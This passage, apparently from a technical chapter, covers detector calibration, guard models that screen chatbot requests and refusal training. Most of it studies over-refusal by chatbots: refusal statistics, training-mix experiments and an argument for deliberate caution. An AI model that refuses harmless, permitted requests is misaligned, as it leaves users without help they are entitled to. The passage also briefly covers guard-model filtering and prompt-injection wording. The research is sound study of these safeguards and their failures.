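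Axelsson describes evidence of this weakness from an evaluation that Lincoln Laboratory ran for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The evaluators inserted attacks into simulated network traffic and tested several detectors that looked for known patterns. Detection rates fell sharply on attacks that the detectors' designers had not seen before. False alarms did not increase, but Axelsson suspected this was because the normal traffic had not changed between training and testing. The evaluation is more than 25 years old and its detectors used predefined patterns, so it doesn't show how far a modern learned classifier's detection rate would fall on new attacks. A developer can measure that by leaving one known kind of attack out of training and testing the detector on it.

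Fraud detectors can also make the bias worse over time, because their alarms affect which frauds are discovered. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) explain in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* that investigators label only the few alerts they have time to check, and that labels for most other payments arrive days later. A detector trained mainly on checked alerts will get many examples of the kinds of fraud it already flags and few of other kinds. In his thesis, Dal Pozzolo trains one classifier on the checked alerts and another on the delayed labels, then combines their scores.

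### Classifiers that screen requests to chatbots

Many chatbot providers run a separate *guard model*, a detector trained on known anomalies that labels each request, and sometimes the chatbot's answer, as safe or unsafe. It works independently of the chatbot's own decision to refuse. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guard models, including its own LLaDA-Guard, on seven collections of requests and answers. The table shows seven of the models. The second column gives precision averaged over all levels of sensitivity, a measure of ranking. The last column gives results on a collection of harmless requests that look harmful.

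| Guard model | Average precision | Expected calibration error | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.138 | 20% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.109 | 23% |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 0.088 | 12% |
| NemoGuard 8B | 0.906 | 0.126 | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 0.095 | 5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.841 | 0.127 | 7% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 0.814 | 0.258 | 72% |

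A strong classifier can have unreliable confidence scores. Qwen3Guard 8B had the best average precision of all 13 models, but a larger calibration error than Llama Guard 3. It also made more mistakes with over 90% confidence than LLaDA-Guard. Weak classifiers are not necessarily better calibrated, as Granite Guardian 2B shows.

Any calibration error on the harmless requests must be an overestimate of danger. That error was 0.24 for both Qwen3Guard 8B and WildGuard, 0.15 for LLaDA-Guard and 0.08 for Llama Guard 3. These requests were chosen because they look suspicious, so the errors on ordinary harmless requests are probably smaller.

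Two other tests suggest that guard models learn features that accompany known harmful examples, even when those features don't make a text harmful. Lek and colleagues attached the same safe answer to a safe request and to an unsafe one, and asked each model to judge only the answer. The unsafe request raised the rate at which models flagged the answer by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. The increase was almost zero for two models that use separate instructions for judging requests and answers. The other test used harmless requests containing words typical of *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in a text to hijack a chatbot. A Granite model flagged 2% of requests with one such word and 11% of those with three. For Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, the share rose to only about 3%, or three or four requests out of 113.

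LLaDA-Guard works differently from most guard models, which read the text and predict a one-word verdict. It hides some of the words and measures how well it can fill them in, first on the assumption that the text is unsafe and then on the assumption that it is safe. Its score is the difference:

$$s = \ln P(\text{text}\mid\text{unsafe}) - \ln P(\text{text}\mid\text{safe})$$

This is an estimate of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. To turn it into a probability, Lek and colleagues assume that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, as they were among the 40,000 training examples. A provider can use the odds formula to replace that assumption with its own base rate.

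LLaDA-Guard's low calibration error applies only to the test collections, because most of them probably contain far more harmful material than ordinary traffic. Lek and colleagues point out that developers often don't know the real ratio of harmful to harmless requests. They attribute the other models' overconfidence to training for a one-word verdict, which encourages shortcuts. But the 13 models also differ in size, training data and probably the share of harmful examples they learned from, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the overconfidence.

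### Setting alarms from a review budget

Investigators who can check $k$ events a day can take the $k$ events with the highest scores. As with the bank's list of 100 payments, this needs no correction for the training mix. If a detector has to respond immediately, its developer can set the threshold at the score that $k$ events exceeded on a typical recent day, which requires no labels. The natural measure of such a system is the share of the $k$ alerts that turn out to be real, which is also the main measure in the later chapters of Dal Pozzolo's thesis.

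To plan the budget, the developer can estimate the number of alarms from the number of events $N$ and the base rate π:

$$\text{alarms} = N\,[\,\pi\times\text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)\times\text{false positive rate}\,]$$

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes a security team that receives 50,000 emails a day, of which 1% are phishing emails that try to trick the reader into giving away passwords or money. A filter with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate would send the team 450 phishing emails and 495 legitimate ones each day. If the false positive rate were actually 1.5%, the team would receive about 740 legitimate ones. That half-point difference would be hard to notice on a balanced test, but it would add nearly 250 unnecessary reviews a day.

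A budget limits the number of alarms to check, but most of them can still be false. On Axelsson's network, an officer who can check about 100 alarms a day could allow a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, but at most 2% of the alarms would be real. A fixed budget also produces the same number of alarms on a day without attacks, and leaves some attacks unchecked on a day with more attacks than the budget covers. The developer can add a second rule that drops any alarm whose true risk is below a set minimum, but that rule needs corrected probabilities.

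### Guaranteeing a false positive rate

Instead of fixing the number of alarms, a developer can limit the share of legitimate events that set one off. *Conformal prediction* does this by comparing each new score with the scores of known legitimate events. Bista and colleagues applied it to email in four steps:

1. Train the detector, then stop changing it.
2. Score $n$ legitimate emails that played no part in the training. Bista and colleagues used 2,000.
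3. For a new email with score $s$, count the legitimate emails that scored at least as high, and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of legitimate emails with a score of at least } s}{n+1}$$

4. Raise an alarm if $p$ is no larger than the chosen limit α.

With α at 1% and 2,000 legitimate emails, the alarm sounds if 19 or fewer of them scored at least as high as the new one. If the new email is also legitimate and comes from the same population, it is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top 20 is 20/2,001, just under 1%. Ties can only lower that chance, because the rule counts them against raising an alarm.

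The value $p$ depends only on how the email ranks among legitimate ones. It is therefore not the probability that the email is phishing, and the guarantee holds whatever the share of phishing in the training set.

Different limits on $p$ can trigger different responses. Bista and colleagues' scheme clears an email automatically if $p$ is above 0.10, sends it to an analyst between 0.01 and 0.10, passes it to a specialist between 0.005 and 0.01, and blocks it at 0.005 or below. Each limit caps the share of legitimate emails that get its response or a stricter one, so the first allows up to 10% of them to be reviewed or blocked, or as many as 4,950 a day for the team described above.

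They tested the method with three detectors on public collections of email, with a target false positive rate of 1%. One was BERT, a small language model that they trained on 26,202 emails, 54% of them phishing or spam. The other two were older chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they only prompted to estimate the probability of phishing. The ordinary method set a threshold using separate labelled emails.

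| Detector | Different scores it gave | Ordinary threshold: false positive rate, sensitivity | Conformal threshold: false positive rate, sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8%, 99.6% | 0.6%, 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0%, 93.8% | 0.8%, 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5%, 88.7% | 0.1%, 56.4% |

The conformal thresholds all met the target, but GPT-4o missed nearly half of the unwanted emails. It gave so many emails the same score that the next lower threshold would have flagged 1.5% of legitimate ones, so the method had to use a threshold that flagged only 0.1%. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o, with some randomness in its answers, produced 105 different scores and raised the share of unwanted emails caught to 73%, with 0.5% of legitimate ones flagged. Two common ways of recalibrating scores changed none of the chatbots' alarms, because they cannot separate emails with equal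 scores.

The comparison probably overstates the conformal method's advantage. The labelled emails for the ordinary threshold included 1,705 legitimate ones, too many for chance to explain why Claude's rate was 4% instead of 1%. The ordinary method more likely handled tied scores badly, and a more careful threshold on the same emails might have done about as well as the conformal method.

For BERT, Bista and colleagues also calculated the results if only 2% of emails were phishing or spam. The conformal threshold reduced false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails and raised precision from 71% to 78%. Both thresholds were within the 1% target, so this gain came from using a slightly stricter threshold. The change in the base rate had a larger effect, lowering BERT's precision with the ordinary threshold from 99% on the roughly even test set to 71%.

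The guarantee doesn't cover precision or sensitivity. If 1 event in 10,000 is an attack, a detector with a guaranteed false positive rate of 1% may still be wrong in 99% of its alarms. The sensitivities in the table may be too high, because the detectors may have partly learned to recognise the email collections. Spam made up 71% of the unwanted emails, and a simple classifier could tell which collection an email came from with 98% accuracy.

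The 1% limit is an average over possible samples of legitimate emails. When Bista and colleagues used samples of 100 emails, BERT's false positive rate averaged 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points, so some samples led to a rate above 1%. They recommend using at least 1,000 emails. Stricter limits require many more, because $p$ cannot be smaller than $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of legitimate examples in the sample. To raise any alarms under Axelsson's limit of 1 in 100,000, a developer would need at least 99,999 legitimate events.

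Those events must also resemble the ones the detector will process. When Bista and colleagues set BERT's threshold using legitimate emails from the energy company Enron and tested it on legitimate emails from another collection, the false positive rate was 2.1%. A security team could cause a similar mismatch by using only emails that its filter had cleared, which would exclude the legitimate emails that look most suspicious. Undetected attacks in the sample cause the opposite problem. If 20 of the 2,000 supposedly legitimate emails are phishing and have the highest scores, a new phishing email has to outscore at least one of them to set off an alarm at the 1% limit. The false positive rate stays low, but the detector misses most attacks of that kind.

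## Choosing the share of harmful requests in refusal training

Developers can check requests with a separate guard model, but they also train the chatbot itself to refuse harmful ones. After a language model has learned to predict text, they train it further on requests paired with good answers, a stage called *instruction tuning*. For *refusal training*, they add harmful requests to this data, each paired with a refusal, usually an apology followed by a short explanation.

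Developers choose the share of harmful requests so that the model learns to refuse reliably, and that share usually has little to do with how often real users ask for something harmful. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful in use but 1 in 11 is harmful in training. If the model behaved like the fraud and medical models described earlier, its estimated odds that a request is harmful would be about 100 times too high, and it would treat a true risk of 1% as a risk of about 50%. The model would then refuse many harmless requests, which researchers call *over-refusal*. Language models may also over-refuse for other reasons, such as misleading words in a request, but researchers can measure how refusals change with the training mix whatever the cause.

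### Early tests of the amount

In 2023, many open chatbots had been trained almost solely to follow instructions. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) gave one of them 50 malicious instructions and got 44 unsafe answers. They then added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions to 20,000 ordinary ones and trained three small models on each mix. GPT-3.5 wrote the answers to the harmful instructions, mostly refusals.

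The models gave less harmful answers with as few as 100 added examples, and improved greatly with 500 to 1,000, or 2% to 5% of the mix. Even 2,000 did not lower their scores on general benchmarks. But Bianchi and colleagues also tested 50 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. When the 2,000 added examples made up 9% of the mix, one model was needlessly cautious in more than half of its answers to these prompts. They suspected that the training data contained too few such harmless requests.

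The wording of the examples mattered as well as their number. A model trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to breaking into a house") more often than a model trained to refuse instructions.

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test while developing Meta's chatbot *Llama 2*. They kept about 900,000 examples of helpful behaviour and varied the number of safety examples from none to about 100,000. More safety data made the answers to risky prompts safer and left average helpfulness unchanged, but it also made needless refusals more common. The models refused at most about 0.05% of ordinary requests, compared with 15% to 27% of 210 *borderline requests*, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones. A borderline test can therefore show a refusal rate hundreds of times higher than most users encounter.

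### When more safety data does not help

Training a finished chatbot further for one task, such as maths or translation, can accidentally weaken its refusals. A common fix is to mix in some safety examples. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (*DataRx*, 2026) tested this fix on three open models and seven tasks, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. They drew the safety examples from two public collections, BeaverTails and Aegis, either at random or with their own selection method. The table shows how often the models gave an unsafe answer to a harmful request, averaged over the seven tasks.

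| Model | No safety data | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, selected | Aegis, random | Aegis, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 20% | 59% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19% | 50% | 12% | 14% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% | 88% | 62% | 38% | 30% |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails to the training data made all three models less safe than using no safety data, even though only about 70 to 100 were added for each model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noisy examples, and one of their comparisons supports this. An existing method that keeps only harmful requests paired with refusals, and balances them across types of harm, lowered the rate for Llama 3 from 59% to 28%.

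Their own method also looks for refusals that the model has not yet learned. It averages the model's internal activations over 100 refusals of harmful requests to get one reference point, $r$, and over 100 harmful answers to get another, $c$. A request and answer with activations $h$ then get a refusal score, averaged over the model's layers:

$$\text{score} = \cos(h, r) - \cos(h, c)$$

Here cos measures how closely two sets of activations point in the same direction. For each example, the method scores the refusal in the safety collection and the model's own answer, then picks the examples with the largest gap between the two scores. If the model already refuses a request, the gap is small and the model would learn little from the example.

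Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of safety data while training the models on maths problems. The models became less safe as the share of BeaverTails examples grew. A small amount of Aegis data made them much safer, but adding more sometimes made them less safe again, possibly because the selected examples covered too few kinds of harm. When safety improved, the models generally refused more harmless requests too.

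Extra examples can also stop helping because the model already refuses nearly everything harmful. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained four small models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, then repeated the experiment with up to 2,048 safety examples. They prepared three versions of each refusal: the refusal sentence alone, the sentence followed by reasons, and the reasons alone. The table shows the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered properly.

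| Safety examples | Refusal sentence only | Sentence and reasons | Reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 46% | 40% | 65% |
| 512 | 32% | 37% | 71% |
| 1,024 | 25% | 36% | 67% |
| 2,048 | 18% | 34% | 66% |

With 256 examples of any version, the model complied with at most 6% of the harmful requests in either of two test sets. Eight times as many examples could lower that figure by only a few points. When the examples used bare refusal sentences, the share of harmless requests the model answered also fell from 46% to 18% with this increase.

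The other three models also answered fewer harmless requests as the number of examples grew. The drop was 12 to 23 percentage points with bare refusals and 9 to 15 points with reasons only. The content of the refusals mattered at least as much as their number. With 2,048 examples, Llama 3.1 answered nearly four times as many harmless requests after training on reasons as after training on bare refusals.

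### Adding harmless requests or rewriting the refusals

Developers can keep the harmful requests and add borderline ones with helpful answers. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) produced 15,000 such training examples. One language model writes a request that looks harmful but isn't, a second judges whether it is harmful, and several others try to answer it. The request is kept only if at least one of them refuses and a final check finds it harmless. Otherwise the first model tries again with the feedback. Each training answer separates the harmless reading of the request from the dangerous one, helps with the first and warns about the second. The researchers mixed 1,300 of these examples with 12,000 general ones.

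A more targeted approach is to write a harmless counterpart to each harmful request. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) wanted a chatbot that refuses to help with political manipulation but still answers factual questions about the same election. They first trained Qwen3-8B only on about 40,000 manipulative requests paired with refusals. Unsafe answers on three broader tests fell from 26% to 0.1%, but the model refused 74% of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal, up from 2%. Those prompts cover far more than politics, so the refusals had spread beyond the training topic.

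López-Ávila and colleagues then tried adding about 5,000 harmless counterparts, which share a topic with a harmful request but ask for something acceptable. On these examples, training penalised any departure from the original model's behaviour. In a separate comparison, they added general harmless requests and varied whether another model or Qwen3-8B itself had written the answers.

Kim and Kim's reasons-only training needs no extra requests. When asked how to blow up a house, a model trained this way replies that doing so is illegal and could kill people, without apologising or saying it can't help.

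The results in the table come from different tests, so they are comparable only within a row. "Not answered" includes answers that were too cautious to be useful.

| Change to the training data | Model | Harmless requests not answered | Effect on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding borderline requests with helpful answers | Llama 3 8B | 55% before, 35% after | Safe responses rose from 95% to 96% |
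| Adding harmless counterparts | Qwen3-8B | 33% before, 4% after | Refusals fell from 92% to 88% |
| Using the model's own answers to general harmless requests instead of another model's | Qwen3-8B | 15% before, 5% after | Unsafe answers rose slightly |
| Giving reasons without the refusal sentence | Llama 3.1 8B | 60% before, 35% after | Compliance stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another |

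The figures for borderline requests come from OR-Bench, which other researchers built. On *FalseReject*'s own test set, the share of useful answers rose from 57% to 99%, but those requests came from the same process as the training data, so OR-Bench better measures how the model handles unfamiliar requests.

Borderline examples can also make a model safer. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained another copy of Llama 3 8B on general reasoning problems, and it responded safely to only 17% of the harmful requests in one test. Adding 1,300 borderline examples with step-by-step reasoning to the training data raised that to 100%, although none of the added requests was meant to be harmful. The model presumably learned from answers in which the dangerous interpretation of a request is identified and avoided. The share of harmful requests therefore doesn't fully measure how much safety training a model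 has had.

Whether the harmless counterparts are worth including depends on how common harmful requests are in use. They prevented 29 needless refusals per 100 harmless requests and let through 4 more of every 100 harmful ones. If both kinds of request are equally common, the change is worthwhile unless letting a harmful request through is more than about 7 times as bad as needlessly refusing a harmless one. If there are 100 harmless requests for every harmful one, that threshold rises to about 700 times. López-Ávila and colleagues tested equal numbers of each. This is a sensible way to measure the two error rates, but it doesn't show which model is better to release. Their evidence also covers one topic and mainly one model.

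Small changes to the refusals had large effects in Kim and Kim's experiments. With Llama 3.1, moving the refusal sentence from the start of the answer to the end raised the share of harmless requests answered from 40% to 56%, and using 15 different wordings raised it to 55%. Refusals that gave a reason naming the requested action did best, at 75%, compared with 63% for those that gave a generic reason, such as that "this kind of behavior" is illegal. Meta's finished version of the model answered 83% of harmless requests and complied with 4% to 7% of harmful ones, so a few hundred well-written examples do not fully match a company's whole training process.

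### Judging the answer instead of the request

In ordinary refusal training, the model has to decide whether a request is acceptable, which often means guessing the user's intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* how fragile this judgment can be. They gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics. It answered one in full and refused the other, which merely sounded more suspicious.

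OpenAI's alternative, *safe-completions*, rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within the limits of a safety policy. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each response then gets a helpfulness score $h$ and a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

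$$\text{reward} = h \times s$$

Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question scores 1 for helpfulness but 0.2 for safety, so its reward is 0.2. A bare refusal scores 1 for safety but only 0.1 for helpfulness, so it earns 0.1. A general answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it. The helpfulness score also counts useful alternatives and clear explanations, so the model can still earn a good reward when it has to refuse.

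A model that judges requests has to weigh how many of the people who ask a question mean harm. The base rate matters less if the model judges its answers instead, because it can give everyone the same general explanation, which is safe even if some of them mean harm. The people who write the policy still have to consider the base rate when they decide how much detail is too much. OpenAI's policy rules out answers that would make harmful action materially easier, and the model still refuses when a user states a harmful intention.

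Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, one with safe-completions and the other with refusals. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, more than half of them about illegal activity. An automated grader rated the safe-completion model's answers safer on *dual-use* requests, which could serve either good or bad ends, and about equally safe on the rest. Human raters judged the answers to 2,000 prompts and considered 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The raters found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%.

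The improvement in helpfulness partly reflects the grading scale. The automated grader gave a bare refusal the lowest of four marks and a refusal with safety advice the second lowest, so a model that adds advice scores higher even when it withholds the same information. The gain was largest, at more than one point, on malicious requests, where this scoring difference matters most, and small on clearly harmless requests, where over-refusal would show.

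Biology is a harder test because many dangerous biology questions look like ordinary research. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, including harmless ones that only looked related, the safe-completion version was about half a point more helpful and equally safe. Yuan and colleagues also compared GPT-5, which learned safe-completions, with o3, which learned refusals. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers to these prompts, 15% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 43% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so safe-completions may explain only part of that gap.

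### How often current models over-refuse

Leading chatbots rarely refuse harmless requests in their developers' standard tests. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on potentially sensitive topics, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Opus 4.6, reports fewer excessive refusals than in other recent Claude models. Anthropic reports that the later Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

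The rates are less reassuring in specialised fields. In tests of cybersecurity coding requests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

In May 2026, researchers gave 19 leading models the same 141 biology research prompts. The prompts came in 47 sets of three, with a harmless, a borderline and a dual-use version of the same kind of task. The models' refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Not all of these refusals were mistakes, because a developer may want a model to refuse the dual-use prompts. But those were only a third of the total. The model with the highest refusal rate must have refused at least 84% of the harmless prompts, even if every prompt it answered was a harmless one.

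A high refusal rate did not mean that a model was good at recognising danger. The researchers measured this with *Youden's J*, the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. Grok 4.20 had the best result, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without getting better at detecting dual-use prompts, so it must have refused more harmless ones. In another part of the analysis, half of the 18 models often gave hedged but useful answers to dual-use prompts, which a count of refusals misses. Three of the 19 models failed to refuse even a separate set of prompts that every model should refuse.

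The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service as through other providers, though the uncertainty is large (between 6 and 78 times, after allowing for similarities among answers from the same model). Almost all of Anthropic's refusals (99.8%) carried the same policy code, which suggests that they came from a standard mechanism around the model rather than from the model's own reasoning about each request.

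Anthropic uses such filters. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that separate classifiers screened every prompt to Claude Fable 5 for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or AI engineering. Flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answered them instead, while developers using the API got a refusal.

A test of the model alone can miss most of the needless refusals that users see. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. But Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early estimate from the company that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the older model, so up to 5% may have involved one. This shows how often a filter can intervene even when the model itself rarely refuses, though the figure is not an over-refusal rate,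 because it counts sessions instead of single requests and some of the switches were surely justified.

A refusal rate averaged over all users can also hide a serious problem for a few of them. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is a harmless biology question and a chatbot refuses 90% of these. Those refusals add only 0.09 percentage points to its overall refusal rate, but a biologist who uses it for work will find it nearly useless. Developers need to report refusal rates for ordinary traffic and for each sensitive field separately.

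### The case for deliberate caution

A model that refuses many harmless requests may still correctly estimate how often requests are harmful. By Elkan's rule, if a missed harm is 10,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, a chatbot should refuse whenever the probability of harm exceeds about 1 in 10,000.

Suppose that 1,000 people ask for the same detailed laboratory procedure and one of them wants to make a weapon. Suppose also that refusing a harmless person does 1 unit of harm and helping the attacker does 10,000. Answering everyone would then do 10,000 units of harm, and refusing everyone would do 999. A developer who knew the base rate exactly would still refuse everyone, even though 999 of the 1,000 refusals would be mistakes.

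Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable at cybersecurity than earlier models. The extra caution makes sense if a more capable model would give an attacker more help. Anthropic expects the model's classifiers to keep blocking some harmless uses. They mistakenly flag fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to be triggered than Opus 5's.

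The argument depends on how much the answer would add to what an attacker could already find. If the same procedure is in a textbook, helping the attacker does far less than 10,000 units of harm, and the refusal mostly inconveniences everyone else. The right threshold also varies by topic, since one that suits questions about pathogens would be far too strict for requests to write an insult.

A partial answer can be better than a full answer or a refusal. Suppose that a general explanation of the laboratory procedure gives harmless users half of what they need and gives the attacker only 1% of the help that a full answer would. The expected harm would be about 500 units from underserving the harmless users and 100 from helping the attacker, or 600 in total, compared with 999 for refusing everyone. This is the best argument for safe-completions on dual-use topics, provided that developers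 can keep the dangerous details out.

Developers who want a cautious model should build the caution into the policy, the refusal threshold or the answers to borderline examples, where they can match it to the possible harm. Adding more refusals to the training mix is a poor substitute, because it also makes the model more cautious about requests that only sound dangerous, such as asking for a place to shoot a photo. Refusing those requests makes nobody safer, however severe the harm from answering a dangerous one would be.

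## Whether over-refusal comes from a wrong base rate or from misleading words

A chatbot that refuses to suggest where to shoot a photo may have learned from its training mix that harmful requests are common, so it overestimates the chance that any request is harmful. Or it may have learned that the word "shoot" is a sign of harm. Developers need to know which mistake it is making, because changing the refusal threshold would fix the first, but they would need new training examples to fix the second.

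### What each explanation predicts

If over-refusal comes from a wrong base rate, the odds formula applies, and training on too many harmful requests multiplies the estimated odds of harm by the same factor for every request. Refusal should become more likely for all requests, even a question about the weather. The ranking of requests should stay the same, so one change to the refusal threshold should correct the over-refusal.

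If the model has learned to rely on misleading words, its estimate of risk should rise only for borderline requests, or lookalikes. It could then rank a question about photography as riskier than a politely worded request for help with a fraud, and no threshold would allow the photography question and stop the fraud. Developers would have to add examples in which the misleading words appear harmlessly.

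Counting refusals isn't enough to tell the two causes apart. If the model's estimated odds of harm are 100 times too high, as in the earlier example, it may refuse a request with a true risk of 1%. But it will still answer a maths problem with a true risk of one in a billion, because it estimates that risk at only one in ten million. So a wrong base rate, like misleading words, would mainly cause refusals of lookalikes. Better evidence comes from how the model responds to requests that nobody could mistake for harmful, and from which kind of training stops the refusals.

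The two explanations overlap. If every training request that contains "exploit" is harmful, the model may learn that all such requests are harmful, which is a wrong base rate for that kind of request. Fithian and Hastie's correction deals with situations like this, where the shift in the log-odds differs for each kind of case.

### Refusal triggers

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for the misleading parts of harmful requests. A *refusal trigger* is what remains of a harmful training request after the signs of harmful intent are removed. For example, GPT-4o changed a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents so that it was about opening the cabinet "legally and securely". It then rewrote each trigger three times, moving further from the original each time. The final version of the filing cabinet request was only about how to obtain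 documents safely from an office.

The researchers fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 8B, which had refused at most 4% of these harmless requests. When the training loss gave refusals a weight of 0.2 and ordinary instructions 0.8, the model refused 71% of the triggers and 45% of the most distant rewrites. The lower rate for the rewrites fits the misleading-words explanation. When the model was trained on refusals alone, it refused 96% of even the most distant rewrites. This looks like an extreme case of a wrong base rate, since the fine-tuning data contained no examples of answering a request.

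In their most informative comparison, they trained one copy of the model with about 22,000 ordinary instructions as the harmless examples and another with 248 harmless requests built from the triggers. They repeated the comparison with reinforcement learning, using a reward based on whether the response was harmful.

| Test | Before training | Fine-tuning, ordinary examples | Fine-tuning, trigger examples | Reinforcement, ordinary examples | Reinforcement, trigger examples |
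|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Database tasks refused | 1% | 99% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| General chat requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% | 7% | 4% |
| Difficult lookalikes refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% | 98% | 57% |
| Harmful requests answered | 86% | 1% | 8% | 8% | 25% |

After fine-tuning with ordinary examples, the model refused 96% of school maths problems, which look nothing like harmful requests. Refusals had risen for nearly everything, as the base-rate explanation predicts. But a wrong base rate can't explain why the trigger examples helped. When 248 of them replaced 22,000 harmless examples, refusals of maths problems fell to 1%, even though the change could not have lowered the relative weight of the refusals.

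Xue and colleagues blame over-refusal on the mismatch between the ordinary instructions and the triggers. The two training sets may have differed so much in style that the model could separate them without learning anything about harm. It may then have refused whatever didn't resemble the ordinary instructions.

With reinforcement learning, refusals rose almost entirely among lookalikes. Trigger examples reduced those refusals from 98% to 57%, but the share of harmful requests the model answered rose from 8% to 25%. A more lenient threshold would also have reduced refusals and increased harmful answers. Xue and colleagues compared separately trained models rather than one model at several thresholds, so a more lenient threshold may explain part of the improvement. It is a less plausible explanation for the fine-tuned models, where refusals of maths problems fell by 95 percentage points while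 answers to harmful requests rose by only 7.

The harmless examples have to resemble the triggers closely. When the researchers built them from rewrites that resembled the triggers less, the fine-tuned model refused 55% to 60% of general chat requests instead of 21%. All these figures come from a search for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which is a poor measure of partial or overcautious answers.

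### Refusal during training

A finished model's refusals don't show how it came to refuse, so Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, followed three open models through fine-tuning on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe refusals. Bianchi and colleagues had tried a similar mix. After fine-tuning, the two larger models refused more than 90% of harmful requests and the smallest about 75%, but the refusal rate for harmless requests that resembled harmful ones also rose above 20%.

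For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the researchers tracked the total probability of a fixed set of refusals in response to three example requests. For an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms, this probability reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training. The model would still usually have answered, so a count of refusals would not have shown the change.

The 10% refusal probability for the hurricane request is some of the best evidence for a base-rate effect, because nothing about hurricanes resembles a harmful request. Refusals made up 4.8% of the training examples, so a model that had learned how often to refuse, but not when, would give every request a refusal probability of about 5%, which is not far from 10%. However, this evidence comes from one request to one small model.

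Lu and colleagues also examined why lookalikes fare worse. Training a model to refuse a harmful request $x$ changes its response to another request $x'$ roughly in proportion to a similarity $K$:

$$\Delta P(\text{refuse}\mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

$K$ is large when changes to the network's parameters affect its responses to two requests in similar ways. The researchers measured it for 25 harmful requests, 25 lookalikes and 25 ordinary ones. Between harmful requests and lookalikes, it was high from the start and hardly changed during ordinary fine-tuning, so training on each harmful example also pushed the model towards refusing the lookalikes.

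Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B. Gradients from harmful requests were much more similar to gradients from lookalikes than to gradients from plainly harmless requests. Gradients from harmful requests were also very similar to each other, so their effects add up, while those from ordinary requests point in many directions and partly cancel out. Refusals may therefore influence a model more than their share of the training data suggests, as if the base rate of harmful requests were higher.

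Chen and colleagues compare over-refusal to the way imbalanced data shift the boundary between classes. But they advise against simply reducing the influence of harmful examples, since that could weaken refusals of harmful requests. The model seems to have some of the information it needs to tell harmful requests from harmless lookalikes, because its internal activations for the two were visibly different in a middle layer, though they overlapped more and more in later ones. Both teams' remedies train the model on lookalikes to keep the two groups apart, which is the kind of fix that makes sense if misleading words are the cause.

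### Refusals of real cyber-defenders

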